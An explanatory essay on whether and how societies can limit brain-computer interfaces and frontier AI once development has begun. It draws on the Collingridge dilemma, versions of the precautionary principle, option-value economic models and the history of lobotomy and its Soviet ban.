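# Can society set limits on neurotechnology and AI once development has started?

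## What it means to stop a technology, and why it gets harder with time

Societies limit technologies through laws, professional rules, treaties and company decisions. These limits often come after laboratories have built a technology, investors have funded it and people have started using it. Artificial intelligence (AI) and neurotechnology are both at that point in 2026. Neurotechnology covers devices and procedures that record from, stimulate or alter the nervous system. People have called for a halt or a slowdown in both fields, but a halt would involve quite different things in each.

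Casey Harrell has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that attacks the nerve cells controlling the muscles. Since July 2023, electrodes in his brain have turned his attempts to speak into text and a synthetic voice. Without the device, he cannot speak coherently (*Brain-computer interface trials are taking off*, 2026). *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface for speech* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) reports that over nearly two years he used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours with no researcher present, produced 183,060 sentences at about 56 words a minute, and kept a full-time job. If a regulator or funder stopped this research, someone would have to decide whether Harrell keeps the device, who repairs it, and how he talks if it fails.

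A company can shut down the servers running its AI model the same afternoon it decides to, without the surgery needed to remove a brain implant. Stopping the technology is harder, because customers have built products on the model, rival companies sell something similar, and any copy outside the company's control keeps working.

### What a brain-computer interface does

Harrell has a brain-computer interface (BCI), a device that turns brain signals into commands for a machine or sends signals into the brain. His electrodes record from the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls speech and other movements. When he tries to talk, software translates the activity into words from a 125,000-word vocabulary, shows them on a screen and reads them aloud in a copy of his old voice, according to NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak* (2026). For the first 280 days, researchers came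 to his home two to four times a week to set up the system. After that, they taught his caregivers to do it.

Harrell's electrodes connect to a computer through two ports on top of his head. Neuralink, which Elon Musk founded in 2016, makes a wireless implant. Vance writes in *The Merge* that in January 2024 a surgeon removed a circle of skull from its first recipient, Noland Arbaugh, and a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex. Other designs lie on the surface of the brain or inside one of its veins. Electrodes closer to the neurons get a better signal, but the surgery is generally riskier.

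Worn BCIs read signals at the scalp without surgery, so a person can stop using one by taking it off. Some require no deliberate action from the wearer, and *Consent in flux* classes these as passive BCIs, which measure ongoing brain activity. In *浦江创新论坛脑机接口大会开幕*, the reporter 黄 (2026) describes trying a headband at a Shanghai conference in December 2026. It calculated a concentration score and started a popcorn machine once the score stayed above a threshold.

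Few people have an implant. Mariska Vansteensel, a BCI researcher at University Medical Center Utrecht, estimated the world total at around 150 in June 2026, compared with 67 trial volunteers up to the end of 2023. Her estimate is probably too low now. 金 (2026) reported in *脑机接口“临床元年”* that in early December about 120 people in China had an implant that had been in place for over a month. Silverman reported in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that Neuralink gave its total as more than 30 in November. Those two figures add up to about 150 without counting the other American, European and Australian trials.

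*Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Xing, Zhang and Tu, 2026) notes that the review behind the figure of 67 counted only long-term clinical trials, while another review with wider criteria found 214 patients. Both numbers are tiny compared with those for deep brain stimulation, an older treatment in which implanted electrodes send pulses into the brain, mostly for movement disorders. *Payers, Proof, and Public Trust* (Jha, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 244,000 people have received it.

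Nearly all BCI implants so far have been for research. The exception is NEO, a device from the Shanghai company Neuracle that helps people with spinal cord injuries grasp objects. China approved it for sale in March 2026, which Scientific American reported as a world first. Surgeons had implanted 12 commercially by mid-November, according to 第一财经's *洪波：今年是我国脑机接口发展具有里程碑意义的一年* (2026).

When an implant's use ends, surgeons can revise the device, remove it (explantation), or leave it inactive in the body, according to Xing and colleagues. Removal requires another operation and can leave components behind. The loss of function may matter more than the hardware. One woman in Utrecht used an implant at home for almost seven years, and for more than three of them it was her only way to start a conversation. She stopped after seven and a half years because her control had become unreliable, though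 nobody found a technical fault. The Centre for Future Generations' *Navigating the Neurotechnology Frontier* says that neurotechnologies have an advantage over most drugs because their effects are often reversible. That may be true of a stimulator's pulses, but it is much less true of the changes people make to their lives once an implant lets them speak.

### How a frontier AI model is trained and run

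Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the companies that build them. Each model is a neural network, a program whose output depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights, which start out random. In training, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. The training program then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have given a higher probability to the one that actually came next. Thousands of specialised chips repeat this step for weeks or months over an enormous body of text. Later rounds of training use the same kind of adjustment to favour answers that people or automatic checks have graded well.

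The product is the file of weights. Running the finished model is called inference. The company loads the weights onto chips, which process a user's request and produce the answer a piece at a time. Ordinary use doesn't change the weights.

Engineers save a model's weights at intervals during training, so a company can halt a run and later resume from the last save, losing little except time and the rent on idle chips. Halting training also leaves every finished model in service. Those models can even become more useful during the halt, because developers connect them to new tools or let them compute for longer on each problem. A company that holds the only copy of a model can withdraw it completely and later restore it, but it can't do this with open weights, which a developer publishes for anyone to download.

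An AI company can undo a decision about its own model far more easily than a surgeon can undo an implant. But an implant stays in one person's head and cannot be copied quickly, as a model can.

### What can be stopped, and how

People who call for stopping a technology may mean its research, development, sale or use, and if one stops, the others can continue.

| What stops | Brain implant | Frontier AI model |
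|---|---|---|
| Research | No new experiments; published results remain available | No new work on training methods; published methods remain available |
| Development | No new devices or trials; earlier participants still carry theirs | No new training runs; finished models stay in service |
| Sale | No new buyers; existing patients still need support | No new customers; the company keeps the weights and may use them itself |
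| Use | The device goes silent or comes out | The servers go off; outside copies still run |

Authorities can also ban one use of a technology without banning the technology itself. The Centre for Future Generations notes that a 2011 French law limits brain imaging to medicine, scientific research and expert evidence in court. The law effectively banned neuromarketing, the use of brain measurements to sell things.

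The means also vary. A ban has no planned end, while a moratorium is a ban that lifts after a set time or when stated conditions are met. Pacing slows the advance of AI capabilities while the work continues. In a staged deployment, each step depends on evidence from the one before, which is how medical devices normally reach the market. In November 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed Neuralink to start a pivotal trial, the kind of study that can support an application to sell a device. Silverman points out that this does not approve the implant itself. A withdrawal takes back something people already have, and Harrell's position and the AI company's differ most on this.

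### The Collingridge dilemma

Collingridge's *The social control of technology* (1980) gives the best-known account of why it is hard to time the control of a technology. People understand how a new technology works much better than they understand its social consequences, so early on they cannot tell what needs controlling. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", Collingridge wrote (quoted by the policy blog Technology Liberation Front, 2018). By the time the consequences show, the technology has become so much a part of economic and social life that control is very difficult, and change is slow and expensive. In his example, a government in 1908 could easily have altered how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution.

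Technology Liberation Front describes the dilemma as in a sense a restatement of the "pacing problem", the complaint that law moves more slowly than technology. The two overlap, but in 1908 even a legislature that could pass a law in a day would not have known what to put in it.

Implanted BCIs are still at the early stage, when little is known about their effects. The longest safety record Xing and colleagues describe for electrodes inside brain tissue comes from BrainGate, an American research programme. It covers 14 people between 2004 and 2021 and includes 68 device-related adverse events, six of them serious. They also cite a trial of a device placed in a vein, which followed four people for a year. That is too short to show whether surgeons could still remove the device much later. A regulator who wanted firm evidence about twenty years of use would have to let some people use implants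 for that long.

Collingridge pointed to entrenched positions, competition, long lead times and scale as reasons a technology becomes harder to change. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, attributes the difficulty to "constituencies that have accreted around the technology" and want it to continue. For BCIs and AI, there are at least five reasons change gets harder over time.

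Stopping a technology gets harder as developers invest more in it. Neuralink took about eight years to reach its first patient and, after ten, still has no product on general sale. An AI company also pays for chips and training before its model earns anything. Cancelling a training run before it starts saves most of that money, but shelving a finished model means giving up the income that was meant to recover it.

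A technology is harder to stop once people depend on it. A ban on new implants in 2015 would have affected a few dozen research volunteers. Today it would affect patients waiting for a device that is on sale, and a ban on use would take away the implants that people like Harrell use to speak. Users also organise. The BCI Pioneers Coalition's *OUR BCI* (2026) sets out participant-led recommendations in 13 areas, including care after a trial ends.

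**Complementary systems.** Users of NEO, a brain-computer interface (BCI), train with a powered glove. Within eight months of the device's approval, a Shanghai insurance scheme was refunding up to 30% of its cost and more than 20 Chinese hospitals had BCI clinics or wards, according to 第一财经's report of a briefing by Hong Bo, a scientist at one of the institutions promoting the field. The glove, the insurance and the clinics each give more people a reason to want the device to stay in use. Software, data centres and office routines build up around AI models in the same way.

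When a company stops alone, its competitors keep the customers and engineers. Besides Neuracle, China has one company with 42 long-term implants and another whose device has gone into more than 40 people. Countries face the same worry about stopping alone.

An order to stop developing a technology does not withdraw the papers already published or erase the methods for training AI models. By the end of 2023, the 21 research groups in the narrower count had published 165 papers on their trials. But a field could still lose some of its know-how during a long halt, even if its papers survive. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that nuclear weapons design depends partly on tacit skill, which designers pass on by working together and which can be lost when they stop.

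The dilemma describes a tendency well but does not prove that control is impossible. Some harms are predictable from the start, such as bleeding from opening the skull, and there are usually years when people know something about a technology's effects and can still act. Calling late control "expensive" also leaves open who pays and whether the harm is worse. Collingridge himself concluded that we should prefer technologies and decisions that are easy to correct later. Staged deployment tries to do this by letting people learn a little at a time before the commitments grow.

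### Whether technology follows its own logic

A more pessimistic tradition doubts that anyone chooses which technologies develop. The French thinker Jacques Ellul argued in *The Technological Society*, first published in 1954, that modern societies select their methods by efficiency. Once a more efficient method exists, its adoption is practically automatic, because those who refuse it lose to those who use it. Techniques also cause problems that require further techniques to fix. Philosophers and historians use the term "technological determinism" for the general view that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to it. If this view is right, a moratorium can only delay a technology.

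Langdon Winner, an American political theorist, examined this tradition in *Autonomous Technology* (1977) and took it seriously without supposing that machines have a will. He argued that many people make small decisions, nobody chooses the combined result, and people then adjust their goals to suit the means they have built. One remedy he proposed was to disconnect a system deliberately for a while to see what people really depended on. His essay "Do Artifacts Have Politics?", published in *Daedalus* in 1980, the same year as Collingridge's book, separated the yes-or-no decision to adopt a technology from later decisions about its design. He thought people have the most freedom when a technology first arrives, and less as they invest in it and form habits around it.

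Critics of determinism study the designs that lost. Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker showed in 1984 that high-wheeled and low-wheeled bicycles competed for years because riders wanted different things, so engineering alone did not determine which design won. The historian Thomas Hughes took a position between determinists and their critics, arguing that society shapes a young technical system more than the system shapes society, but that the balance shifts as the system grows.

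Neurotechnology gives some support to the critics of determinism. Caps, surface electrodes, threads and vein implants exist side by side. China allows the sale of an implant, while the United States still requires trials. Deep brain stimulation won FDA approval in 1997, but Jha and colleagues, whose first author works for a BCI company, report that only 1% to 2% of eligible American patients with Parkinson's disease or essential tremor have it in a given year. They attribute this to obstacles such as the perception of risk. Whatever the cause, an effective technology has been available for decades without being widely adopted. A determinist can reply that these examples concern only how a technology develops and how fast, and that the outcome is the same. But that reply could be used to explain any delay, and speed matters a good deal to anyone who needs ten years of safety data before deciding.

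### Comparing one limit with another

Past and present attempts to halt a technology are better evidence of whether a particular halt can work than general arguments like these, which do not settle the question. Asking the same five questions about each attempt makes them comparable.

- **Who could stop the work?** With an implant it may be the FDA, a hospital's ethics board, the manufacturer or the patient. With an AI model it may be the company, a government or the owner of the data centre. Some of those who call for a stop have no power to order one.
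- **On what evidence?** Some limits follow recorded injuries. Others rest on a forecast, or on the precautionary principle, under which a serious threat can justify action before anyone has proved the harm.
- **At what stage?** A limit on research comes before most of the costs that Collingridge described; a limit on use comes after them.
- **Did the limit hold?** Work can move abroad, continue under another name, or resume when attention fades. A limit can also outlast its reasons.
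- **What would allow work to resume?** A restart condition is the stated evidence or event that ends a halt, such as a completed safety study. Without one, supporters and opponents of a moratorium have no agreed way to tell when it has done its job.

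## The precautionary principle and the value of waiting

People who want to limit a technology before it has hurt anyone usually appeal to the precautionary principle, which comes in several versions. Economists have another argument for delay, based on option value, which is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. People often confuse the two arguments, but they can lead to different conclusions. If waiting would provide no new information, option value gives no reason to wait, but a precautionary rule may still require it.

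### What the versions of the principle require

The best-known wording of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the declaration on environment and development that governments agreed in Rio de Janeiro in 1992. The principle, reproduced in GDRC's *The Rio Declaration*, covers "threats of serious or irreversible damage" and states that "lack of full scientific certainty shall not be used as a reason" for putting off cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. A government that follows it may still decide not to act, but not on the grounds that the science is uncertain.

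In January 1998, a group of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists drew up a stronger version of the precautionary principle at the Wingspread centre in Wisconsin. IATP's *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) calls for precautionary measures when an activity threatens human health or the environment, even if science has not fully established some of the causes and effects. It places the burden of proof on "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public", and calls for decisions to consider every alternative, "including no action".

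The philosopher Neil Manson pointed out in 2002 that versions of the precautionary principle share a structure. Each describes a threat, sets how much evidence of it is enough to act on, and prescribes a response. They differ in all three.

| Version | Threat | Evidence required | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (Rio) | Serious or irreversible damage | Less than full certainty | Uncertainty does not excuse delay; measures should be cost-effective |
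| Strong | Any possible risk to health, safety or the environment | Speculative evidence, above a low bar of plausibility | Strict regulation, even at high cost |
| Burden of proof (Wingspread) | Harm to health or the environment, with no minimum severity | Some causal links still unproven | Precautionary measures; the activity's proponents must make the case for it |

The description of the strong version comes from *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003), the best-known attack on it. Sunstein borrows a finer classification of responses from the legal scholar Richard Stewart. A regulator might keep exposure well below the lowest level known to do harm, require the best available technology, or prohibit the activity until its proponents show that it poses "no appreciable risk".

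How restrictive a burden of proof is depends on what has to be proved. A company that wants to sell a high-risk implant in the United States already has to give the FDA reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. If companies instead had to show that their devices posed no appreciable risk, none could sell an implant that requires opening the skull.

### Sunstein's objection

Sunstein, an American law professor, accepts the weak version. He calls it a truism, though a useful one against industries that demand unambiguous proof of harm. He argues that the strong version gives no guidance, because it forbids any course that carries a possible risk of harm. Regulation carries such risks too, since it can take away benefits or push people towards worse substitutes. Anyone who applied the strong version consistently would therefore have to reject regulation, inaction and everything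 in between.

One of his examples is arsenic in American drinking water. Cutting the limit from 50 parts per billion to 10 would have cost more than $200 million a year, and estimates of the lives saved ranged from five a year to over a hundred. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency worried that the expense would close some local water systems and leave people to dig private wells, where the water could be worse. A strong precautionary rule would forbid both the old limit and the new one, because either could cause harm. Drug approval has the same problem, since long testing protects patients from bad drugs but also delays good ones, and some people die waiting for them.

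Casey Harrell, who has ALS, speaks through a brain implant. Nobody knows what electrodes do to brain tissue over several decades, so the strong precautionary principle forbids more implants. It also forbids stopping, because without implants, people who lose their speech to ALS would stay unable to talk.

Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems to give guidance only because people look at some risks and overlook others. They feel losses more sharply than forgone gains, trust nature more than they should, and react to the size of a disaster without considering how likely it is. Governments are selective too, with Europe more cautious than the United States about hormones in beef and the United States more cautious about mad cow disease.

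The Wingspread wording can avoid the contradiction because it puts the burden of proof only on the proponents of an activity, and a regulator who refuses permission is not proposing one. But this requires a reason to count a death caused by a device for more than a death caused by its absence, and the statement doesn't include one.

Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defends the shifted burden on the more practical ground that it requires firms to research the risks of what they make. This seems to me a fair demand for both new products and close copies of existing ones, since a manufacturer usually knows its product best and may profit from not looking hard for risks. The requirement doesn't remove the trade-off Sunstein describes, but it would give regulators better information for making it.

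### Gardiner and Steel on when precaution applies

In 2006, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to defend the precautionary principle by narrowing it. He started from maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Applying maximin to every decision would be absurd, because people could never cross a road. Gardiner took from John Rawls three conditions under which the rule becomes reasonable: the decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, they care relatively little about what they could gain above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, and the other options have outcomes they could not accept.

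Medical implants fail the second condition badly, since a paralysed person has a great deal to gain. It is hard to say whether frontier AI meets even the first condition, that no reliable probabilities exist, because people do offer estimates. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) cites an expert survey with a median estimate of about 10% for existential risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses a figure of 75% from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for the chance of catastrophe if development runs at full speed. The two estimates are of somewhat different things, but a gap that wide is at least some evidence that nobody has a reliable figure. The second condition is just as hard to settle, because someone who expects AI to cure diseases will not agree that the gains matter little.

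Gardiner also limited the rule to "realistic outcomes". Otherwise any imaginable catastrophe would trigger it, including catastrophes caused by the precaution. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster notes that others have proposed similar tests, including one called the "anti-paranoia requirement". Allies of AI companies have raised a similar objection in politics. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, which said that a Californian bill on frontier AI would make developers "engage in speculative fiction about imagined threats". A plausibility test is sensible, but it leaves open which outcomes are realistic, which was the original disagreement about AI.

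Philosophers have also questioned the principle's foundations. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes that Gardiner's rule matches people's intuitions about the standard environmental cases. Buchak (2023), in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*, distinguishes two reasons for focusing on the worst case. One is that the probabilities are unclear, so people should decide as if they were unfavourable. The other is risk aversion, which can apply even when the probabilities are known. Buchak thinks risk aversion supports the precautionary principle better. If so, the case for precaution would remain even if people agreed on the probability of an AI catastrophe.

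Daniel Steel, another philosopher, answered Sunstein more directly in a 2015 book. He argued that precautions should be proportionate to the threat, and split proportionality into two requirements. Consistency means that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also condemn it. Efficiency means preferring, among the precautions that pass this test, those with fewer bad side effects.

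A regulator applies the consistency test by setting how severe a harm must be and how strong the evidence for it must be, then applying the same standard to harms the proposed limit would cause. Suppose the standard is "serious injury, supported by a plausible mechanism". An indefinite ban on medical implants fails, because the harm to people who cannot speak without one is serious and far better documented than the implants' long-term danger. Restricting implants to small trials with years of follow-up probably passes. A halt to frontier AI passes if the standard is human extinction and nobody can describe a realistic way for the halt to cause it. If the standard is "many preventable deaths", the halt may fail, because delaying medicines could also cause many deaths.

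Because Steel's test lets people choose the standard, it answers the charge that the principle forbids everything, but people can be expected to choose a standard that suits them. In its 2000 guidelines, the European Commission also called for proportionality and consistency, but by consistency it meant treating a new risk like similar past risks. It also called for examining the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, which is much closer to Sunstein's position than to the Wingspread statement.

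### The case against a bias towards standing still

In the mid-2000s, Max More, a philosopher who advocates using technology to enhance human beings, proposed the proactionary principle as a rival to the precautionary principle. Under More's principle, people are free to innovate by default, and those who want restrictions bear the burden of proof. They should rely on science rather than popular fears, account for the opportunities a restriction would destroy, and keep any measure proportionate to the likely harm.

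More's list corrects an omission, because when a benefit never arrives, it is hard to identify the people who went without it. But his burden of proof has the opposite weakness to Wingspread's. As in the Collingridge dilemma, if critics must show harm before anyone may restrict a technology, and the evidence appears only after wide use, they will often succeed too late.

*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) offers a way to check whether people resist a change, in this case cognitive enhancement, only because they are attached to the way things are. Suppose a safe, affordable treatment could raise human intelligence, and some people predict that the long-term results would be bad, perhaps because of boredom, inequality or better weapons. Bostrom and Ord ask those people whether safely lowering intelligence would be good. Nearly all would say no. They are then committed to the view that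 the present level is about right, and they need to explain why. LessWrong's *Reversal test* quotes the rationale that when a quantity could take many values, its actual value is unlikely to be one of the few best ones.

There is fairly strong evidence that people favour what they already have. In one survey of Californian electricity customers, 60.2% of the group with reliable service chose to keep it, and only 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that another group had. In that second group, 58.3% preferred to keep their less reliable service, and 5.8% wanted the more reliable one. Opposite needs presumably do not explain the difference between the groups.

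Bostrom and Ord accept that an objection to change can pass the reversal test, and Clarke (2016) argues that the test applies in fewer circumstances than they suppose. The test also leaves out medical safety, which is most of what regulators currently have to decide about implants. Applied to the pace of AI, the test requires anyone who thinks development should go neither faster nor slower to explain why the current speed is right.

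A person might oppose an irreversible increase in some quantity without believing that its present value is ideal, because they could still raise it later but could never lower it again.

### Option value in a two-period example

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher set out this argument in 1974 for decisions about developing natural land, and Claude Henry independently reached a similar result that year. A developer who waits can still build on a valley next year, but nobody can restore the original valley after it is built on. If people will know more next year, building now gives up the chance to use that knowledge. Arrow, Fisher and Henry showed that this loss matters even to a decision-maker who cares only about average results, not risk.

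Suppose using a new technology now yields a benefit of 10 in the first period. In the second period, it turns out to be either safe, with probability 0.8, or harmful, with probability 0.2. If it is safe, using it in that period yields a benefit of 50. If it is harmful, it causes a loss of 100 if nobody can withdraw it, and no loss if they can.

| Choice | First period | If safe (0.8) | If harmful (0.2) | Expected total |
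|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use now, cannot withdraw | 10 | 50 | −100 | 30 |
| Wait and learn, then decide | 0 | 50 | 0 | 40 |
| Use now, can withdraw | 10 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then use | 0 | 50 | −100 | 20 |

If using the technology now is irreversible, its expected value is 10 + (0.8 × 50) − (0.2 × 100), or 30. Waiting gives up the first 10 but avoids the expected loss of 20, so its expected value is 40. If people can withdraw the technology freely, they should use it now, for an expected value of 50. If they would learn nothing by waiting, they would face the same gamble a period later without the first 10, so waiting would be worth 20.

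The learning need not be perfect. If a delay has a chance *r* of exposing a harm that exists, waiting is worth 20 + 20*r*, which beats irreversible use now only when *r* is more than one half. So people who ask for a delay need to explain what they expect to find out and why they are likely to find it. With perfect learning, the probability of harm only has to be above 0.1 for waiting to beat irreversible use.

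Publishing an AI model's weights counts as irreversible use. Using a model that only its developer holds is close to reversible, and using an implant is somewhere in between.

### The Acemoglu–Lensman model

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman extended this reasoning to a technology that spreads through a whole economy and keeps improving. In their model, every sector starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one whose output grows faster. The new technology may have a disastrous flaw. If it does, the disaster happens at a random time, and some sectors that have switched cannot switch back.

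Acemoglu and Lensman make four assumptions that matter a lot for the results:

- The damage grows in proportion to the technology's capabilities.
- After a disaster, the damage exceeds what the technology produces, so every sector that can go back should do so.
- People learn by waiting. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, whether or not anyone uses the technology.
- Society is neutral towards risk, so any caution comes from irreversibility alone.

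A planner should move a sector to the new technology once the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with it. When the two technologies suit every sector equally well, the rule is

N − O > μλη × [O ÷ (ρ − o) + (δ − 1)N ÷ (ρ − n)]

Here N and O are a sector's output with the new and old technologies, and *n* and *o* are their growth rates. On the right, μ is the current probability that the technology has the flaw, λ is the yearly rate at which a flaw would become apparent, and η is the chance that the sector could not switch back. The bracket adds the lost future output and the lasting damage, where δ is the damage as a multiple of the new technology's output and ρ is the rate at which society discounts the future.

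As years pass without a disaster, μ falls and the new technology's advantage over the old one grows, so more sectors meet the condition. Sectors with the least potential for damage adopt the technology first. Adoption is slow at first and typically speeds up once people are fairly sure that no disaster is coming.

In their numerical example, Acemoglu and Lensman set the initial chance of a flaw at 20%, twice the survey figure for existential risk, because they also wanted to cover lesser harms. They assume that a flaw takes 20 years on average to appear, that half the sectors that adopt the technology cannot switch back, and that damage ranges from one to five times output. Under their learning rule, the chance of a flaw falls to about 8% after 20 years without one appearing and 3% after 40. The planner takes about 40 years to adopt the new technology everywhere if it grows at 2.6% a year,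 compared with 2% for the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8%.

Under this rule, a better technology spreads more slowly for two reasons. Its potential damage grows faster, and most of its benefit lies far in the future, so a delay of a few years loses little of that benefit. With these numbers, adoption of the faster-growing technology does start sooner in the safest sectors, after about 9 years instead of 18, but it starts later in the most dangerous ones. As the growth rate approaches the discount rate of 4%, adoption falls towards zero.

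The figures of 40 and 60 years are too tentative to use as advice. Acemoglu and Lensman call their paper a first attempt, and the paradox depends on damage growing with capability. When they hold the damage fixed in their *Online Appendix*, faster growth leads to faster adoption, and adoption is much quicker overall. Smaller damages also reverse the effect of growth, though some delay remains worthwhile. They think damage that grows with capability fits AI better. This seems right for cyberattacks or disinformation, but less clearly so for a harm such as lost jobs, where policy could change how much people suffer.

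In this model, private firms would adopt the new technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order if the most harmful uses are profitable. A tax set separately for each sector could correct both problems. Where governments can't set such taxes, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen, while letting firms in other sectors decide whether to adopt it.

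### When people learn only from use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, rejects the assumption that learning comes from waiting. He assumes that people discover a harm only by using the technology, and that wider use makes discovery more likely. If adoption can be reversed, learning becomes a reason to adopt faster, and even a planner who expects a short-run loss may go ahead to find out whether the technology is harmful. If adoption is irreversible, an optimistic planner should hold back somewhat, while a pessimistic one may still want a limited start.

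Gans's assumption changes the two-period example. Suppose that using the technology at a share *x* of full scale exposes a harm with probability *x*, and that nobody can undo what they have adopted. The expected total is then 20 + 30*x* − 20*x*², which peaks at 31.25 when *x* is three quarters. Full use gives 30 and no use gives 20, so the best policy is close to full use.

The result is different if a small trial can reveal everything. Using the technology at a tenth of full scale would then be worth 39, almost as much as the 40 from waiting and learning. The value of staged deployment therefore depends on how much each stage can show about the next. For example, BrainGate's long-term safety record covers 14 people, so a complication that affects one patient in a hundred would have about an 87% chance of not appearing among them.

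Developers of both technologies can learn from tests before release and from use afterwards. Engineers can test an electrode's materials in a laboratory, but only long use in people shows how well it lasts. AI developers can test a model for dangerous skills before release. Gans thinks laboratory tests are weakest where the harm depends on how people respond, as with AI's effect on students' motivation.

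Delay can provide protection as well as knowledge. Gan models an AI company that divides its computing power between customers, more capable models and safety research. In the scenario, one policy that puts safety research first leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed, and reduces the value of five years' services by 13%. But the result depends on how productive safety research is, which Gan acknowledges nobody has measured. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can keep the monthly risk under the chosen ceiling without delaying development by more than a year.

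In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model learning both by using a technology and by waiting. In their model, a firm knows more than its regulator, but it gains more than society does if the technology goes well, or suffers less if it goes badly. They show that the regulator gets the best guaranteed result, across all the ways the firm might learn, by capping how far the firm can scale up in each period and adjusting the cap as evidence arrives. The firm can still go slower than the cap, and when it does so because it fears bad news, society benefits too.

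They also judge that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments now seems premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm by June 2026, when they were writing, and scaling up had taught people a great deal. The point about learning is a good one, because it suggests that at least some of the learning had to come from building the systems. The lack of harm is weaker evidence. In the two-period example, waiting is the right choice when it reveals the truth, even though the technology turns out to be safe four times out of five.

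## Psychosurgery: limits on a brain treatment already in wide use

Psychosurgery is surgery on the brain to change a person's emotions, thoughts or behaviour. Its best-known form, lobotomy, permanently cut connections between the frontal lobes and the rest of the brain. Option value is a reason to start an irreversible treatment like this on a few patients and study them closely. Instead, doctors performed tens of thousands of lobotomies and learned far less from them than they could have, and the procedure earned a Nobel Prize 14 years after the first operations.

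### How lobotomy spread

The Swiss psychiatrist Gottlieb Burckhardt removed parts of the cortex from six patients in the late 1880s and claimed success in three. Other doctors criticised him so strongly that he stopped, according to the review *Magnetic Resonance-Guided Focused Ultrasound Surgery for Obsessive-Compulsive Disorders*.

In 1935 the Portuguese neurologist Egas Moniz heard that removing frontal lobe tissue had calmed monkeys and chimpanzees. He and the surgeon Almeida Lima then tried to get the same effect in psychiatric patients, first by injecting alcohol into the frontal lobes and later by cutting them with a special instrument. *A historical overview on the rise and downfall of psychosurgery* (Porfyri and Tarantili, 2025) gives his results for the first 20 patients: 35% lost all their symptoms, 35% improved mildly and 30% did not improve. Moniz had no comparison group. *The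 Evolution of Modern Ablative Surgery* points out that in 1937 he called the operation "always safe" without citing a single adverse event.

The neurologist Walter Freeman and the neurosurgeon James Watts brought the operation to the United States in 1936. Their first patient, Alice Hammatt, had depression. Six days after surgery she was agitated and disoriented and had trouble with language, but they considered the operation a success. By 1950 the two had operated on more than 1,000 people.

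Asylums were overcrowded and had few treatments, and many veterans needed psychiatric care after the Second World War. The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare's *Use of Psychosurgery in Practice and Research* (1977), which contains a national commission's findings, gives an estimate of 40,000 American lobotomies, most of them in the decade after 1945. El-Hai's *Godfather of the Lobotomy* puts the American total at 40,000 to 50,000 and the world total at up to 100,000.

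Surgeons in England and Wales operated on more than 10,000 people between 1942 and 1954. A study published in 1961 found that over 40% had recovered or greatly improved, though *Family influence and psychiatric care* cautions that the study came too early to assess long-term effects. According to Hare (1952), in *The Results in 178 Cases of Prefrontal Leucotomy*, British doctors usually chose patients for whom other treatments had failed and who had a negligible chance of recovering unaided. Doctors could easily credit the operation when such patients improved, but they needed a comparison group to know how many would have improved without it.

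Moniz, who called the operation leucotomy, shared the 1949 Nobel Prize in medicine "for his discovery of the therapeutic value of leucotomy in certain psychoses" (Nobel Prize Outreach, *Egas Moniz*).

### The Soviet ban of 1950

Soviet hospitals had used leucotomy since 1944. In 1950 the Communist Party newspaper *Pravda* printed a letter from two provincial doctors attacking it as pseudoscience, and the health ministry quickly called a meeting of its scientific council. *Why was psychosurgery prohibited in the USSR?* (Lichterman, 2006) draws on the unpublished record of that meeting. Supporters defended leucotomy as a last resort for a growing number of hopeless patients. Critics compared its results to the ideas of "American imperialists, who are looking for robots". On 9 December the ministry banned the operation for contradicting Ivan Pavlov's theory of physiology.

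The Soviet dispute over leucotomy was partly medical. According to *Banning the Soviet Lobotomy* (2017), some psychiatrists saw mental illness as a process involving the whole body and thought the injury from the operation mattered more than any change in behaviour. Between 1947 and 1949, psychiatrists competing for control of institutions began attacking their rivals with party slogans. The party then took up the dispute in its own campaign against Western influence, while persecuting Jewish psychiatrists. After the ban, several leading Jewish psychiatrists and neurosurgeons lost their jobs on the pretext that they had performed leucotomies.

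The critics were right that lobotomy did serious damage. But because the ban was based on Pavlov's theory, better results in patients would not have answered the objection, and there was no workable condition for lifting the ban. Soviet surgeons returned to psychiatric operations only in the early 1980s, with more precise methods.

### Why lobotomy declined elsewhere

The use of lobotomy fell sharply in the United States during the 1950s. Chlorpromazine, the first effective antipsychotic drug, came into psychiatric use in France in 1952 and went on sale in the United States in 1954. Reports of harm were also accumulating. Follow-up studies found that patients had lost drive and concentration, and judges in Michigan later summarised the evidence as "a general bleaching of the personality".

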